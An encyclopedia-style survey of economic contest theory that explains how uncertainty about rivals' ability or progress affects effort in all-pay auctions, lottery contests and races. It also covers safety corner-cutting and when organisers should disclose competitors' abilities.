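# Contests and technology races in which competitors are unsure of each other's strength or progress

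## Contests, races and what competitors may not know about each other

In economics, a contest is a competition in which each side spends effort, such as money, labour, time or soldiers, to win a prize, and the losers do not get their effort back. Elections, lawsuits, wars, lobbying, sport and patent races are all contests. Beviá and Corchón (2024), in *An Introduction to Contests*, contrast contests with markets, where people trade things they already own rather than fight over who will own them. The fight can use up much of the prize's value. Alexander Graham Bell faced 600 lawsuits over his telephone patent, and the economist Gordon Tullock argued in 1967 that such struggles consume most of the profit a monopoly brings.

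In the simplest models, competitors know exactly how strong their rivals are, but real competitors seldom do. A drug company can only guess how far a rival's laboratory has got, and a government may miscount another's missiles. The overall effect on a contest is not obvious, because uncertainty can make competitors try harder or ease off. A competitor that would have given up had it known how far behind it was may keep trying, and one that would have fought hard against a known equal may underestimate its rival and relax.

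### Four kinds of contest

Contests differ first in how effort determines who wins. In an all-pay auction, the competitor who makes the most effort is certain to win. For example, if a call centre offers a bonus to whoever makes the most calls in a month, only one person gets the bonus, even though everyone has spent effort making calls.

In a lottery contest, also called a Tullock contest, each competitor's chance of winning equals their share of total effort. In a raffle, for example, someone who buys 30 of the 100 tickets has a 30% chance, and someone who buys one ticket can still win. Chowdhury, Kovenock and Mukherjee (2024), in *Experimental Research on Contests*, describe how a single number connects this kind of contest to the all-pay auction, in which the highest effort always wins. The number is a power to which each competitor's effort is raised before the shares are calculated.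 With a power of 0, effort makes no difference and the winner is chosen purely by chance. A power of 1 gives the raffle, and as the power grows without limit, the contest approaches the all-pay auction. The power therefore measures decisiveness, or how surely a small lead wins. In a rank-order tournament, the best performance always wins, but luck affects performance, which is effort plus a random shock.

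A war of attrition is a contest won by whoever is willing to wait longest. If two flatmates each hope the other will do the washing-up, both live with the dirty plates until one gives in. The winner might have held out for another week but doesn't have to. For this reason, Baye, Kovenock and de Vries (1996), in *The all-pay auction with complete information*, class the war of attrition as a second-price all-pay auction. Each competitor's bid is the longest they are willing to wait, and each loser pays their own bid while the winner pays only the runner-up's.

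The last kind is the race, in which effort adds up over time and the first to reach the finish line takes the prize. For example, when two reporters chase the same story, only the one who files first has a scoop. Racers can change their pace along the way if they learn something about each other, unlike the call centre's staff, who in effect submit their totals without seeing anyone else's.

### What a competitor may not know

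Competitors in a race may not know each other's ability or progress. Ability is a fixed trait that makes effort easier, more productive or more worthwhile for a competitor, and progress is how far the competitor has come. For example, two parties of climbers might be racing to be first up an unclimbed mountain, on opposite faces and out of each other's sight. One party may not know how fit the other is, how badly it wants the summit, or how far up it is. Ability stays the same throughout the race but progress changes, so a sighting from several days ago is still good evidence of how well the other party climbs but poor evidence of where it is now.

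A climbing party may also not know how long its rival can hold out. The rival may have food for three more days or for ten, which matters more than speed if a storm pins both parties down. It may also have turned back already, in which case the first party keeps risking frostbite even though it no longer has a rival. A party that has never climbed so high before does not know its own ability either.

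Game theorists similarly distinguish traits from events. Harsanyi (1967), in *Games with Incomplete Information Played by "Bayesian" Players, I-III*, separates *incomplete* information, where players lack facts about the game itself, such as a rival's costs or resources, from *imperfect* information, where they have not seen earlier moves or chance events. Not knowing a rival's ability is incomplete information, while not knowing its progress is mostly imperfect information, since progress depends on what the rival has done and how lucky it has been. Most of the theory of one-shot contests deals only with uncertainty about ability.

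### No, private and public information

How much competitors know about ability comes in three standard cases, and Wasser (2010), in *Rent-seeking Contests under Symmetric and Asymmetric Information*, sets them out along a timeline. Chance first gives each competitor a cost of effort. Later each learns its own cost, and later still everyone learns everyone's. If the contest takes place before anybody has learned anything, it is a contest with no information. If it takes place when each competitor knows only its own cost, information is private. If it takes place at the end, information is public. (Economists usually say "complete" for public, and often just "incomplete" for private.)

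In the no-information case, competitors do not know even their own costs, so each can only base its decisions on the average cost. In Wasser's model, they all behave exactly as they would in a contest where everyone knows that all competitors have average costs.

Private information is harder, because it seems to start an endless regress. How hard a competitor should try depends on how able it thinks its rival is. It also depends on how able the rival thinks the competitor is, since that affects how hard the rival tries, then on what the rival thinks the competitor thinks, and so on. Harsanyi avoided this regress by imagining a lottery before the game that assigns each player a "type", which in a contest is usually its ability. Each player sees only its own type, but all of them know the lottery's odds.

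Competitors can be in a Bayesian equilibrium if they know how abilities are distributed, even if they don't know each other's ability. Each competitor's plan gives its best choice for every ability it might have, given the others' plans. Suppose two cooks enter a competition, and both know that half of all entrants are trained and half are self-taught. Each cook follows the same plan, which is to practise for ten evenings if trained and four if self-taught. The plan is an equilibrium if ten evenings is the best choice for a trained cook, and four the best for a self-taught cook, when the rival is equally likely to practise for ten or four. A trained cook doesn't use the self-taught half of the plan herself, but it still matters because her rival doesn't know she is trained and must allow for both possibilities.

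The most demanding part of the definition is "correct beliefs". A competitor in Bayesian equilibrium may be surprised by the particular rival it meets, but it always knows how likely each kind of rival is. Harsanyi extended his theory to players whose beliefs fit no common lottery, and modeling people who overrate themselves requires a similar extension.

### When everyone knows everyone's ability

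A contest with public information is the benchmark for measuring the effects of uncertainty. Two competitors value the prize at v and w, where v is larger. These values can also represent ability. Baye and colleagues point out that if two competitors want the prize equally but one needs half the effort for the same result, that competitor behaves just like someone who wants it twice as much.

In the all-pay auction, both competitors randomise how much they spend, because a predictable choice could be exploited. If the weaker competitor were sure to spend 0.3, the stronger would spend slightly more and win. The weaker would then do better to spend nothing, but the stronger would respond by spending almost nothing, which would give the weaker a reason to compete again. The stronger therefore picks any amount between 0 and w with equal likelihood, where w is the prize's value to the weaker and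 so the most the weaker would spend. The weaker stays out altogether with probability 1 − w/v, where v is the prize's value to the stronger, and otherwise picks from the same range. Neither can then improve on its plan. The weaker breaks even on average whatever it spends in that range, and the stronger gains v − w on average.

Kirkegaard (2010), in *Incomplete Information and Rent Dissipation in Deterministic Contests*, gives the average efforts as w/2 for the stronger competitor and w²/(2v) for the weaker. These sum to (w/2)(1 + w/v).

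Competitors in the lottery contest do not need to randomise. Each adds effort until one more unit would raise its expected winnings by exactly one unit. Suppose the stronger competitor values the prize at v and exerts effort x, the weaker values it at w and exerts effort y, and their total effort is T. An extra unit of effort raises the stronger competitor's chance of winning by y/T², so it stops where vy/T² = 1. Similarly, the weaker competitor stops where wx/T² = 1. Therefore y = T²/v and x = T²/w, and adding the two gives T = vw/(v + w).

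In an even match, with v = 1 and w = 1, total effort is 1 in the all-pay auction, the whole value of the prize, and 0.5 in the lottery contest. If w is halved to 0.5, the total in the all-pay auction drops to 0.375. The weaker side stays out half the time, and the stronger side, facing less competition, halves its average effort from 0.5 to 0.25. In the lottery contest the total drops to about 0.33, as the weaker side cuts its effort from 0.25 to 0.11 and the stronger side only to 0.22. This fall in effort when competitors know they are unevenly matched is called the discouragement effect. Chowdhury and colleagues report that in laboratory contests, too, the effect is stronger on the weaker side.

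The comparison flatters the effect, though. Halving w makes the match uneven, but it also makes the competitors weaker on average, and weaker competitors try less anyway. Drugov and Ryvkin (2020), in *Hunting for the discouragement effect in contests*, press this objection and conclude that the effect has no robust basis in the theory of one-shot contests. Total effort in the lottery contest is half the harmonic mean of the two values, so whether a wider gap lowers it depends on how one widens the gap. Other ways of spoiling the even match give different answers:

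| v and w | Change from the even match | Total effort, all-pay auction | Total effort, lottery contest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 1 | none | 1 | 0.50 |
| 1 and 0.5 | weaker underdog | 0.38 | 0.33 |
| 1.5 and 0.5 | wider gap, same ordinary average | 0.33 | 0.38 |
| 1.5 and 0.75 | wider gap, same harmonic mean | 0.56 | 0.50 |
| 2 and 1 | stronger favourite | 0.75 | 0.67 |

In the all-pay auction, every departure from equality in the table lowers total effort. In the lottery contest, total effort rises when the favourite's value doubles, because the underdog's effort falls only slightly, from 0.25 to 0.22, while the favourite's rises from 0.25 to 0.44. Drugov and Ryvkin construct a rank-order tournament in which total effort always grows with the gap between competitors. The discouragement effect is therefore a safe assumption when the highest effort is certain to win, but a doubtful one when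 luck plays a large part.

Effort also depends on what the competitors know about each other. If neither knows which of them is stronger, the weaker has no reason to lose heart and the stronger has no reason to coast. Kirkegaard objects that "it is quite a stretch" to suppose that a challenger knows precisely how much the incumbent values the prize. He finds that once values are even slightly private, a small advantage for one side can raise total effort in the all-pay auction. But two competitors who know they are equally strong fight as hard as the all-pay auction allows, so hiding abilities may lower effort in close contests even though it raises effort in lopsided ones.

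### Effort and corner-cutting

Mealem and Nitzan note in *Contest effort* that economists who study lobbying treat effort as waste and look for ways to reduce it, while those who design contests often want as much of it as possible. Designers also differ in which measure of effort they care about. Vojnović (2017) notes in *Contest Theory* that a firm running an online competition may care only about the best entry, and so about the largest single effort, although most of the theory is about total effort, the sum of all competitors' efforts averaged over their possible abilities.

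A dangerous race can end in disaster as well as a win. Climbers racing up a mountain can go faster by training and climbing harder, or by leaving their ropes in camp. Leaving the ropes is corner-cutting, which means lowering the safety level, the precaution a racer takes, to gain speed. Formal models usually put the safety level on a scale from 0 to 1, and in the basic ones it is the probability that the winner's technology causes no disaster. If a disaster would also hurt the losers and bystanders, speed itself may be harmful, and a rule that a sales manager would call a success could be bad for everybody else.

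Effort and corner-cutting do not always rise and fall together. A competitor that learns it is hopelessly behind may give up, in which case the discouragement effect is useful because it also ends the corner-cutting. The competitor may instead decide that only a gamble can still win, and skip safety precautions.

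## How hard competitors try when abilities are private

A competitor that knows only its own ability has to choose one level of effort to use against any rival it might face. How it chooses is clearest in the all-pay auction, because luck plays no part there.

### When the highest effort always wins

Suppose two competitors each value a prize at some amount between 0 and 1, with every amount equally likely. Each knows its own value but not the other's. (As before, a high value can also stand for high ability.) Suppose also that the rival spends b(w) if its value is w, and that b(w) rises with w. A competitor that spends b(z) then wins if the rival's value is below z, which happens with probability z. If the competitor's own value is v, it gains vz − b(z) on average.

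The competitor picks the z that makes this gain largest. Raising z slightly adds to expected winnings at the rate v and to spending at the rate b′(z), so the best z is where b′(z) = v. For the plan to be an equilibrium, a competitor with value v must want to spend b(v), so the best z must be v. Therefore b′(v) = v for every v. Since a competitor that places no value on the prize spends nothing, b(v) = v²/2.

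A competitor with a value of 0.2 therefore spends 0.02, a tenth of what the prize is worth to it, while one with a value of 1 spends 0.5, or half. Effort rises steeply because higher ability makes the prize worth more and a win more likely. Amann and Leininger (1996), in *Asymmetric All-Pay Auctions with Incomplete Information*, explain the formula by comparison with an ordinary sealed-bid auction, in which only the winner pays. In that auction, a competitor with value v would bid v/2, the average value of the rivals weaker than itself. In the all-pay auction it pays even when it loses, so it multiplies this bid by its chance of winning, which is v.

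Neither competitor needs to randomise, because a rival that does not know v cannot predict v²/2. They would need to if values were public. Amann and Leininger prove that the two-player contest has only one equilibrium, and that as the uncertainty shrinks, the distribution of spending approaches the one produced by randomising in the public case. Randomising in public-information models can therefore represent slight uncertainty about the rival.

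When there are n competitors, one that spends b(z) wins if all n − 1 rivals have values below z, which happens with probability zⁿ⁻¹. The same steps give b(v) = ((n − 1)/n)vⁿ.

| Competitors | Effort at value 0.5 | Effort at value 0.9 | Effort at value 1 | Total effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.125 | 0.41 | 0.50 | 0.33 |
| 3 | 0.083 | 0.49 | 0.67 | 0.50 |
| 5 | 0.025 | 0.47 | 0.80 | 0.67 |
| 10 | 0.001 | 0.31 | 0.90 | 0.82 |

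Weak competitors nearly give up as the field grows, because they can win only if every rival is even weaker. A competitor with a value of 0.5 beats a single rival half the time, but beats nine rivals only once in 512 contests. The strongest competitors try harder, since they can no longer count on all their rivals being weak. But fewer competitors belong to this group as the field grows, because adding one competitor to a field of n raises effort only for those with values above 1 − 1/n². That threshold is 0.75 when a third competitor joins two, and 0.99 when an eleventh joins ten. A competitor with a value of 0.9 tries hardest in a field of four and less hard in larger fields.

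### Sharper competition

A contest can be made more competitive by adding competitors or by moving prize money from the lower places to the higher ones. *The effect of competition in contests* (Baranski and Goel, 2025) studies the second change when competitors come in a limited number of ability types. Competitors in this model again choose their effort at random, because each may face a rival of its own type. Each type draws its effort from its own range, and the ranges sit end to end without overlapping, so an abler competitor always beats a less able one.

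Suppose three competitors share prize money of 1. Each has a cost of either 1 or 3 per unit of effort, with equal probability, and only it knows which. If first and second place earn 0.5 each, Baranski and Goel's formulas give an average effort of 0.21 for a low-cost competitor and 0.07 for a high-cost one. If the winner takes everything, the low-cost competitor's average effort doubles to 0.42, while the high-cost competitor's falls to 0.03. A high-cost competitor facing a low-cost rival could realistically hope only for second prize, so it has little reason to try once that prize is gone. A low-cost competitor now has to beat both rivals to earn anything, whereas with two equal prizes it had no reason to outdo another low-cost competitor as long as both beat the third.

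Whether the gain outweighs the loss depends on how common each type is. With four competitors of two types, moving money from third prize to second raises average effort if the expected share of weak competitors is at most two-thirds, and lowers it if the share is higher. Moving money to first prize raises average effort however many are weak, provided each unit of effort is no harder than the one before. This last result depends on abilities being private. Baranski and Goel find that if everyone knows all competitors are equally able, and each unit of effort is as hard as the one before, the division of the money makes no difference to total effort.

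All these models assume that a competitor can't infer anything about its rivals' abilities from its own. This is doubtful when competitors learn from the same evidence. A drug company whose early trials suggest a large market has reason to expect tougher competition, since other companies have probably seen similar results. Baranski and Goel cite work by Liu and Chen showing that when abilities are strongly correlated, abler competitors don't necessarily try harder.

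### When effort only buys a better chance

Luck blunts these differences. Take a lottery contest between two competitors for a prize of 1, again with private costs of 1 or 3, equally likely. Let x be the effort of a low-cost competitor and y that of a high-cost one. As in the public case, an extra unit of effort raises a competitor's chance of winning by its rival's effort divided by the square of their total effort. Each competitor adds effort until this gain, averaged over the two rivals it might face, equals its own cost:

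½ · x/(2x)² + ½ · y/(x + y)² = 1 for the low-cost competitor

½ · x/(x + y)² + ½ · y/(2y)² = 3 for the high-cost competitor

Multiplying the first equation by x and the second by y turns both left-hand sides into 1/8 + xy/(2(x + y)²), so the right-hand sides, x and 3y, are equal too. Substituting x = 3y into the first equation gives x = 1/8 + 3/32 = 7/32, or about 0.219, and so y = 7/96, or about 0.073.

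Both types bear the same cost, 0.219, but the low-cost competitor exerts three times as much effort and wins 62.5% of the time. In an all-pay auction with the same costs, the low-cost competitor would always beat a high-cost rival, and its average effort would be about 0.42. The high-cost competitor's effort would be almost unchanged, at 0.08.

The low-cost competitor's effort of 0.219 lies between the 0.25 it would choose against a rival known to be its equal and the 0.19 it would choose against one known to be weaker. Fey (2008), in *Rent-seeking contests with incomplete information*, noticed in a numerical example that competitors with private costs in a two-sided lottery contest never try harder than they would against a rival known to be their equal. Wasser proved this for every distribution of costs. An extra unit of effort raises a competitor's chance of winning most when the rival's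 effort equals its own. A competitor unsure of its rival has to allow for mismatches, in which extra effort helps less. Wasser's calculations suggest that this limit does not hold with three or more competitors. When a third joins two, those with very low costs try harder, as they do in the all-pay auction, while those with high costs try less hard.

The discouragement effect also persists when abilities are private. If the high cost were 9 instead of 3, the low-cost competitor would cut its effort from 0.219 to 0.17, because its weaker rivals would be less of a threat. Malueg and Yates (2004), in *Rent Seeking With Private Values*, find the same pattern when values rather than costs are private. Both sides compete less aggressively when there is more scope for lopsided matches, even though neither knows whether its own match is lopsided.

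### Why formulas are rare

With two types, there are two equations, which can be solved in a few lines of algebra. If costs can take any value in a range, there is one equation for every possible cost, and each contains an average over the efforts of all the other types. The all-pay auction avoids this difficulty because only the ranking of efforts matters, so a competitor needs to know how likely its rival's effort is to be lower than its own, but not how much lower. In a lottery contest, the amount of effort also matters, so solving for one type's effort requires knowing the efforts of all the other types.

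Researchers have therefore mostly relied on numerical solutions, special cases, existence proofs and approximations. Hurley and Shogren computed equilibria numerically in 1998, with only a few possible types, and Malueg and Yates found an exact solution by limiting each player to two possible types. Fey proved that an equilibrium exists for two competitors whose costs are equally likely to lie anywhere in a range. Wasser extended this to other continuous distributions and to more competitors, but had to add a small fixed amount to everyone's effort in the formula for the chance of winning. Gallice (2017) notes that the general problem "rapidly becomes intractable" and offers an approximation in *An approximate solution to rent seeking contests with private information*.

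Ewerhart's *Rent-seeking contests with independent private values* completely solves one exception, a family of continuous distributions. The competitor in the middle of the distribution spends the largest share of its value. In the all-pay auction with evenly spread values, the share keeps rising up to the highest value. A strong competitor in a lottery contest already has a good chance against most rivals and gains little by raising it further, but in an all-pay auction it loses the whole prize if it falls just short of a strong rival.

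Theorists have had more success in showing that equilibria exist. Einy, Haimanko and colleagues (2013), in *Tullock Contests with Asymmetric Information*, prove that every lottery contest with a finite number of possible situations has an equilibrium in which nobody randomises. Ewerhart and Quartieri (2019), in *Unique equilibrium in contests with incomplete information*, give broad conditions under which there is only one equilibrium, and allow for competitors with limited budgets. But budget limits can prevent an equilibrium. If everyone knows that only one of two competitors has any money, the standard lottery contest has no equilibrium, because that competitor wins for certain with any positive effort, however small, and so could always win with less.

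Sorokin and Matros (2026), in *Suppression and Empowerment in Contests*, get round the missing formulas by changing the rule that turns effort into a chance of winning. Under their rule, effort falls in a straight line as cost rises, whatever the distribution of costs, as long as efforts are close enough together for the rule to give sensible probabilities. Computers can also approximate solutions to contests that can't be solved with algebra. Bichler, Fichtl and Oberlechner (2023), in *Computing Bayes Nash Equilibrium Strategies in Auction Games*, divide abilities and efforts into small steps and let simulated players adjust until none can do noticeably better, which takes seconds for simple contests. The lack of formulas therefore hinders general proofs more than predictions about a particular contest.

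### When one side is stronger or knows more

So far both competitors have had equal prospects and been equally unsure of each other, but Amann and Leininger also solve all-pay auctions in which everyone knows that one side is likely to be stronger. In their example, both competitors' values lie between 0 and 1, but the favourite's averages 0.83 and the underdog's 0.67. An underdog with a value below 3/8 spends nothing, which happens in 9 contests out of 64.

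An underdog who does compete may try harder than the favourite. If both value the prize at 0.8, Amann and Leininger's formulas give an effort of 0.38 for the underdog and 0.17 for the favourite. The favourite expects a weaker rival and thinks a modest effort will probably be enough, while the underdog expects a stronger one and knows that a modest effort would probably be wasted. A reputation for strength can therefore cause the favourite to lose to an equally able rival.

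One competitor may also know more than the other about the prize's value. Suppose that two mining companies lobby for a concession that is worth the same to both, but only one has surveyed the ground. Wärneryd (2003), in *Information in conflicts*, shows that in a lottery contest like this, the company without the survey can be more likely to win. If the concession is worth either 1 or 4, with equal probability, the formulas of Einy and colleagues give the uninformed company an effort of 0.56. The informed company's effort is 0.19 if the ground is poor and 0.94 if it is rich, which also averages 0.56. The uninformed company wins 75% of the poor concessions and 37.5% of the rich ones, or 56% overall.

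The informed company is still better off, because it wins mostly when winning is worth more. Its average profit is 0.81, against 0.56 for its rival. The number of wins is therefore a poor measure of which side was better informed. How often the informed side wins also depends on the role of luck and the number of competitors. Wärneryd (2013), in *Common-value contests with asymmetric information*, finds that the two sides win equally often in an all-pay auction, and Einy and colleagues give an example with more than two competitors in which the best-informed one wins most often.

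*The Value of Information in Asymmetric All-Pay Auctions* (Seel, 2013) considers a competitor that does not know the size of its rival's head start. Suppose two firms compete for a contract worth 1 to each, and the incumbent has already done part of the work for an earlier client. This head start is progress rather than ability, since it counts towards the incumbent's total but does not make further work easier. The incumbent knows how large the head start is, while the challenger knows only how likely each size is.

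The challenger can first ask whether it would make a profit if the incumbent did no more work. An effort of 0.4 would then win whenever the head start was below 0.4, so it is worth making only if the chance of such a head start is above 40%. If head starts are equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 0.99, every effort up to 1 passes this test, and the challenger competes as though there were no head start, with an average effort of 0.5. If the range is instead 0 to 1.01, every effort fails the test, so the challenger does nothing and the incumbent wins without further effort. A tiny change in the challenger's beliefs about the incumbent's progress therefore determines whether the challenger competes.

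This sudden switch also determines whether the incumbent gains by keeping its head start secret. An incumbent with a small head start of 0.1 would make an average profit of 0.1 if the challenger knew about it. If secrecy deters the challenger, the incumbent's profit rises to 1, but if the challenger competes anyway, the incumbent gains nothing from secrecy. Firms with small head starts have the most to gain, because the challenger may stay out for fear that the head start is large.

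If the challenger is instead unsure how much the incumbent values the prize, Seel finds no such switch, and the incumbent always benefits on average from secrecy. An incumbent that values the prize more will work harder for the same improvement in its chances, so incumbents with different values choose different efforts, and some effort is always worthwhile for the challenger. Incumbents with different head starts, however, all value an improvement equally. Uncertainty about a rival's progress can therefore prevent a contest altogether, whereas uncertainty about its ability changes effort gradually.

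## Whether revealing abilities raises or lowers total effort

An organiser who knows the competitors' abilities can announce them to everyone before the competitors choose their efforts. A leak or a published test result can also make this private information public. Revealing abilities can raise effort in close matches and lower it in lopsided ones, so the effect on total effort depends on how large each change is and how often each kind of match occurs.

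### Revelation in the all-pay auction

Morath and Münster (2008), in *Private versus complete information in auctions*, show that in all-pay auctions where competitors' values are independent, total effort is lower on average when those values are public.

When two competitors' values are equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1, making those values public lowers average total effort by a sixth. With private values, total effort averages 1/3, as in the last section. With public values, total effort is w/2 + w²/(2v), where v is the higher value and w the lower. The lower value averages 1/3, so the first term averages 1/6. The second term averages 1/9, which brings the total to 5/18, or about 0.28.

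This also holds for other distributions. Under the private-value plan from the last section, each competitor's average effort is the same as if it exerted effort equal to its rival's value whenever the rival was weaker and none otherwise, so total effort averages w. When values are public, total effort averages less than w because the weaker competitor sometimes stays out.

Kovenock, Morath and Münster (2010), in *Information sharing in contests*, show that competitors' expected profits are the same whether the values they place on the prize are private or public. They also show that making values public reduces expected total effort by exactly the expected value lost when the prize goes to the competitor who values it less. This never happens when values are private, but when they are public both sides randomise their effort, and a competitor with a value of 0.5 beats one with a value of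 0.9 in 28% of contests.

The loss of effort shrinks as the number of competitors grows. When values are public, only the two strongest competitors make an effort, and in a large field their values are usually close. With evenly spread values, revelation reduces total effort by a sixth when there are two competitors, but by only 1/22 when there are ten. Boosey, Brookins and Ryvkin (2026), in *Entry and disclosure in group contests*, prove that revelation still lowers total effort when individuals can skip the contest and take up an alternative. The weakest competitor to enter can profit only if nobody else enters, so revelation doesn't change who enters.

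These averages combine very different matches:

| Values | Total effort, private | Total effort, public |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 and 0.1 | 0.41 | 0.06 |
| 0.9 and 0.5 | 0.53 | 0.39 |
| 0.9 and 0.9 | 0.81 | 0.90 |
| 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 0.2 and 0.2 | 0.04 | 0.20 |

Revealing abilities raises total effort when competitors are evenly matched and lowers it when they are not. The proportional increase is largest when both are weak. Each had assumed that its rival was probably stronger and had almost given up, so learning that the rival is just as weak gives both a reason to compete. Revealing abilities raises total effort in about 41% of pairs, but the reductions in the other 59% are larger.

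### Whether competitors would reveal their own abilities

Since average profits are the same either way, competitors lose nothing on average from a binding agreement that both will reveal their values. Kovenock and colleagues find that, without such an agreement, each does better by keeping its value secret, whatever the other does.

Revealing its value can hurt even a strong competitor that hopes to scare off its rival. In the example with evenly spread values, a competitor with a value of 0.9 makes an average profit of 0.41 if neither side reveals anything. If it alone reveals its value, the formulas of Kovenock and colleagues give a profit of only 0.30. Rivals with values below 0.33 give up, but they would have made little effort anyway. Rivals with values above 0.43 try harder than before, because they now know that a modest effort is unlikely to win.

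Both secrecy and disclosure are possible if competitors decide whether to reveal their values after learning them. Both competitors may reveal if each would assume that a silent rival's value exactly equals its own and compete accordingly, since silence then brings no advantage. But this equilibrium is fragile, because neither strictly prefers to reveal. In the all-pay auction, public information is therefore more likely to come from an organiser, a regulator or a leak than from the competitors themselves.

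### Revelation in the lottery contest

In the lottery contest of the last section, two competitors each have a cost of 1 or 3, with equal probability. When both costs are public and the prize is 1, total effort is 1 divided by the sum of the two costs.

| Match | Probability | Total effort, private | Total effort, public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both low-cost | 1/4 | 0.438 | 0.500 |
| One of each | 1/2 | 0.292 | 0.250 |
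| Both high-cost | 1/4 | 0.146 | 0.167 |
| Average | | 0.292 | 0.292 |

Revealing abilities again raises effort in even matches and lowers it in uneven ones, but here the changes cancel exactly, leaving average total effort unchanged. Malueg and Yates found this result for two equally likely types. It requires both competitors to choose their efforts at the same time. If one moves first and the other sees its effort, total effort is higher when abilities are private than when they are public, as Ludwig (2011) shows in *Contests*.

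The equality also disappears if one type is more common. If 80% of competitors have low costs, revealing abilities raises average total effort from 0.396 to 0.407. If 20% have low costs, revealing abilities lowers it from 0.212 to 0.207. Wasser found this pattern, and Serena (2021), in *Harnessing beliefs to optimally disclose contestants' types*, proved it for two-player lottery contests and less decisive versions.

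Serena's explanation depends on what a competitor thinks its rival believes. When most competitors are strong, a weak one expects a strong rival who assumes an even match and tries hard. In the example with 80% low-cost competitors, this discourages the weak competitor so much that its effort is 0.060, less than the 0.063 it would choose if both sides knew the match was uneven. Revealing abilities removes this extra discouragement. When most competitors are weak, uncertainty has the opposite effect. A strong competitor expects a weak rival who wrongly assumes an even match and so tries fairly hard, which forces the strong competitor to try harder in response.

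Wasser's calculations for continuous distributions of costs show that neither private nor public information always produces more effort. If costs are equally likely to lie anywhere between 0.5 and 1.5, total effort with five competitors is 0.89 when costs are private and 0.85 when they are public. If everyone also starts with 0.1 units of effort already made, which gives luck a larger role, total effort is slightly higher when costs are public, at 0.438 against 0.435. With two competitors and no starting effort, effort per competitor never differs by more than 0.0015 between the two cases in any distribution he tried. Whether abilities are private or public therefore matters much less in these lottery contests than in the two-player all-pay auction.

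### When competitors do not know their own ability

In the no-information case, competitors with a cost of 1 or 3 act as though everyone's cost were 2. Total effort is 0.25, compared with 0.292 under either private or public information. Wasser proves that total effort in the lottery contest is never higher with no information about costs than with public information. It is also never higher than with private information, provided all competitors have the same average cost.

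This ranking can flip if competitors are unsure how much they value the prize rather than how costly their effort is. A competitor who knows its own type behaves the same whether its cost is 3 or it values the prize at 1/3, so total effort stays at 0.292 under both private and public information. A competitor who does not know its type acts on the average of the values 1 and 1/3, which is 2/3, whereas an average cost of 2 is equivalent to a value of only 1/2. Total effort under ignorance therefore rises to 0.33, the highest of the three cases.

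Wasser reports that Morath and Münster also found higher total effort when competitors don't know their own values than when each privately knows its own, in two-player all-pay auctions with uncertain values. If values are evenly spread between 0 and 1, competitors who don't know their own values both act as though the prize were worth 0.5 to them. Their total effort averages 0.5, compared with 0.33 when each knows only its own value and 0.28 when each knows both values.

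### When revelation raises effort in the all-pay auction

Morath and Münster's result depends on each competitor having its own value for the prize. Suppose instead that a mining concession is worth the same to two companies, each of which has surveyed half of it. The concession's value is the average of the two survey results, each equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1.

If the companies keep their results secret, a company with result s spends s²/2 under the formula of Kovenock and colleagues. A competitor with a private value of s would spend the same, so total effort again averages 1/3. If the companies share their results, both know what the concession is worth. They are then evenly matched and together spend its full value, which averages 1/2. If only one shares, total effort averages 5/12.

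Sharing private values can reveal that one company values the prize more than the other, whereas sharing information about a prize worth the same to both can only remove a difference in their estimates. A company with a good survey result profits because its rival doesn't know how valuable the concession is, and it loses this profit when the result becomes public. The companies would therefore refuse an agreement to share survey results, though they would not object to an agreement to share their private values.

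Revealing information can also raise effort when the competitors are teams. In the model of Boosey and colleagues, the team with the best single effort wins, and everyone who joined it enjoys the prize, so members are tempted to hold back, hoping a teammate will do the work. Boosey and colleagues compare three policies, in which members learn nobody else's value, only their teammates' values, or everyone's values.

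With two teams of two, evenly spread values and everybody taking part, the sum of the two teams' best efforts is 0.33 under the first policy, 0.53 under the second and 0.47 under the third. Effort rises under the second policy because members learn who on their team is strongest. The others can then leave the work to her, and she can no longer hope that somebody else will do it. Learning about the other team lowers effort from 0.53 to 0.47, as it does in contests between individuals.

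If joining a team means giving up something else, full revelation has a second benefit for the organiser, because it attracts more members. When teams don't know each other's values, a weak member can win only if her team's leader is the strongest person in the contest. Full revelation makes joining more attractive because the second-strongest leader sometimes wins too. Boosey and colleagues find that full revelation can then produce either more or less effort than revelation within teams. If most potential members care very little about the prize, it can produce less effort than revealing nothing. These results assume that each team agrees to rely on its strongest member.

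One competitor's effort may also help the other. When two firms race for a patent that rivals can easily imitate, for example, research by the firm investing more can make the other firm's research more productive. Sorokin and Matros call this empowerment, and they call it suppression when the higher investment makes the other side's effort less effective. In their model, an organiser who wants as much effort as possible should reveal everything under empowerment and nothing under suppression. This result depends on their rule for choosing the winner. Ordinary lottery contests always involve suppression, yet revealing abilities raises effort in them when strong competitors are common.

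### Partial and private disclosure

Besides telling all competitors everything or nothing, an organiser can announce only some results, add noise, or tell each competitor something different.

*Information Disclosure in Contests* (Zhang and Zhou, 2014) studies a lottery contest in which everyone knows how much one competitor values winning, but only the other competitor knows its own value. If the hidden value can take only two levels, partial disclosure never produces more total effort than the better of full disclosure and secrecy. Full disclosure is better if the known value is above the square root of the product of the two levels, and secrecy is better if it is below. For example, if the hidden value is either 1 or 2.25, full disclosure is better when the known value is above 1.5. A competitor that learns its rival is strong tries harder if it is strong itself, but less hard if it is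 weak.

With three or more ability levels, partial disclosure can do better. If the known competitor is very strong, the organiser should still reveal everything. If it is a little weaker, the organiser should identify each of the lower levels but not distinguish between the top two.

When both abilities are private, Serena finds that the best policy in a lottery contest is to reveal them only if both competitors are strong, however common strong competitors are. In the example with costs of 1 or 3, this raises average total effort from 0.292 to 0.299. Two strong competitors learn that they are equal and compete hard. When nothing is revealed, a strong competitor can infer that its rival is weak, but a weak competitor learns nothing about its rival, so it is not discouraged as it would be if it knew that its rival was strong. The organiser must commit to the policy before seeing the abilities,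 and the competitors must believe that it will keep that commitment.

In the all-pay auction, a deliberately vague announcement can raise total effort well above its level under either full disclosure or no disclosure. Another paper called *Information Disclosure in Contests* (Chen, 2019) considers two competitors who each value a prize at 1 or 2 with equal probability. Total effort averages 1.25 with no disclosure and 1.125 with full disclosure. Suppose the organiser instead announces a "close match" whenever the two values are equal and in half of the cases when they differ, and announces a mismatch otherwise. Total effort then averages 1.4375.

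After hearing "close match", each competitor thinks there is a two-thirds chance that its rival is its equal. Both compete so hard that their expected profits fall to zero, even when they are unequal. With this message, the organiser gets most of the extra effort that even matches produce, and avoids discouraging competitors in half of the mismatches by not telling them they are mismatched. The competitors know how the organiser chooses its announcements, so the policy works without deceiving them about the odds.

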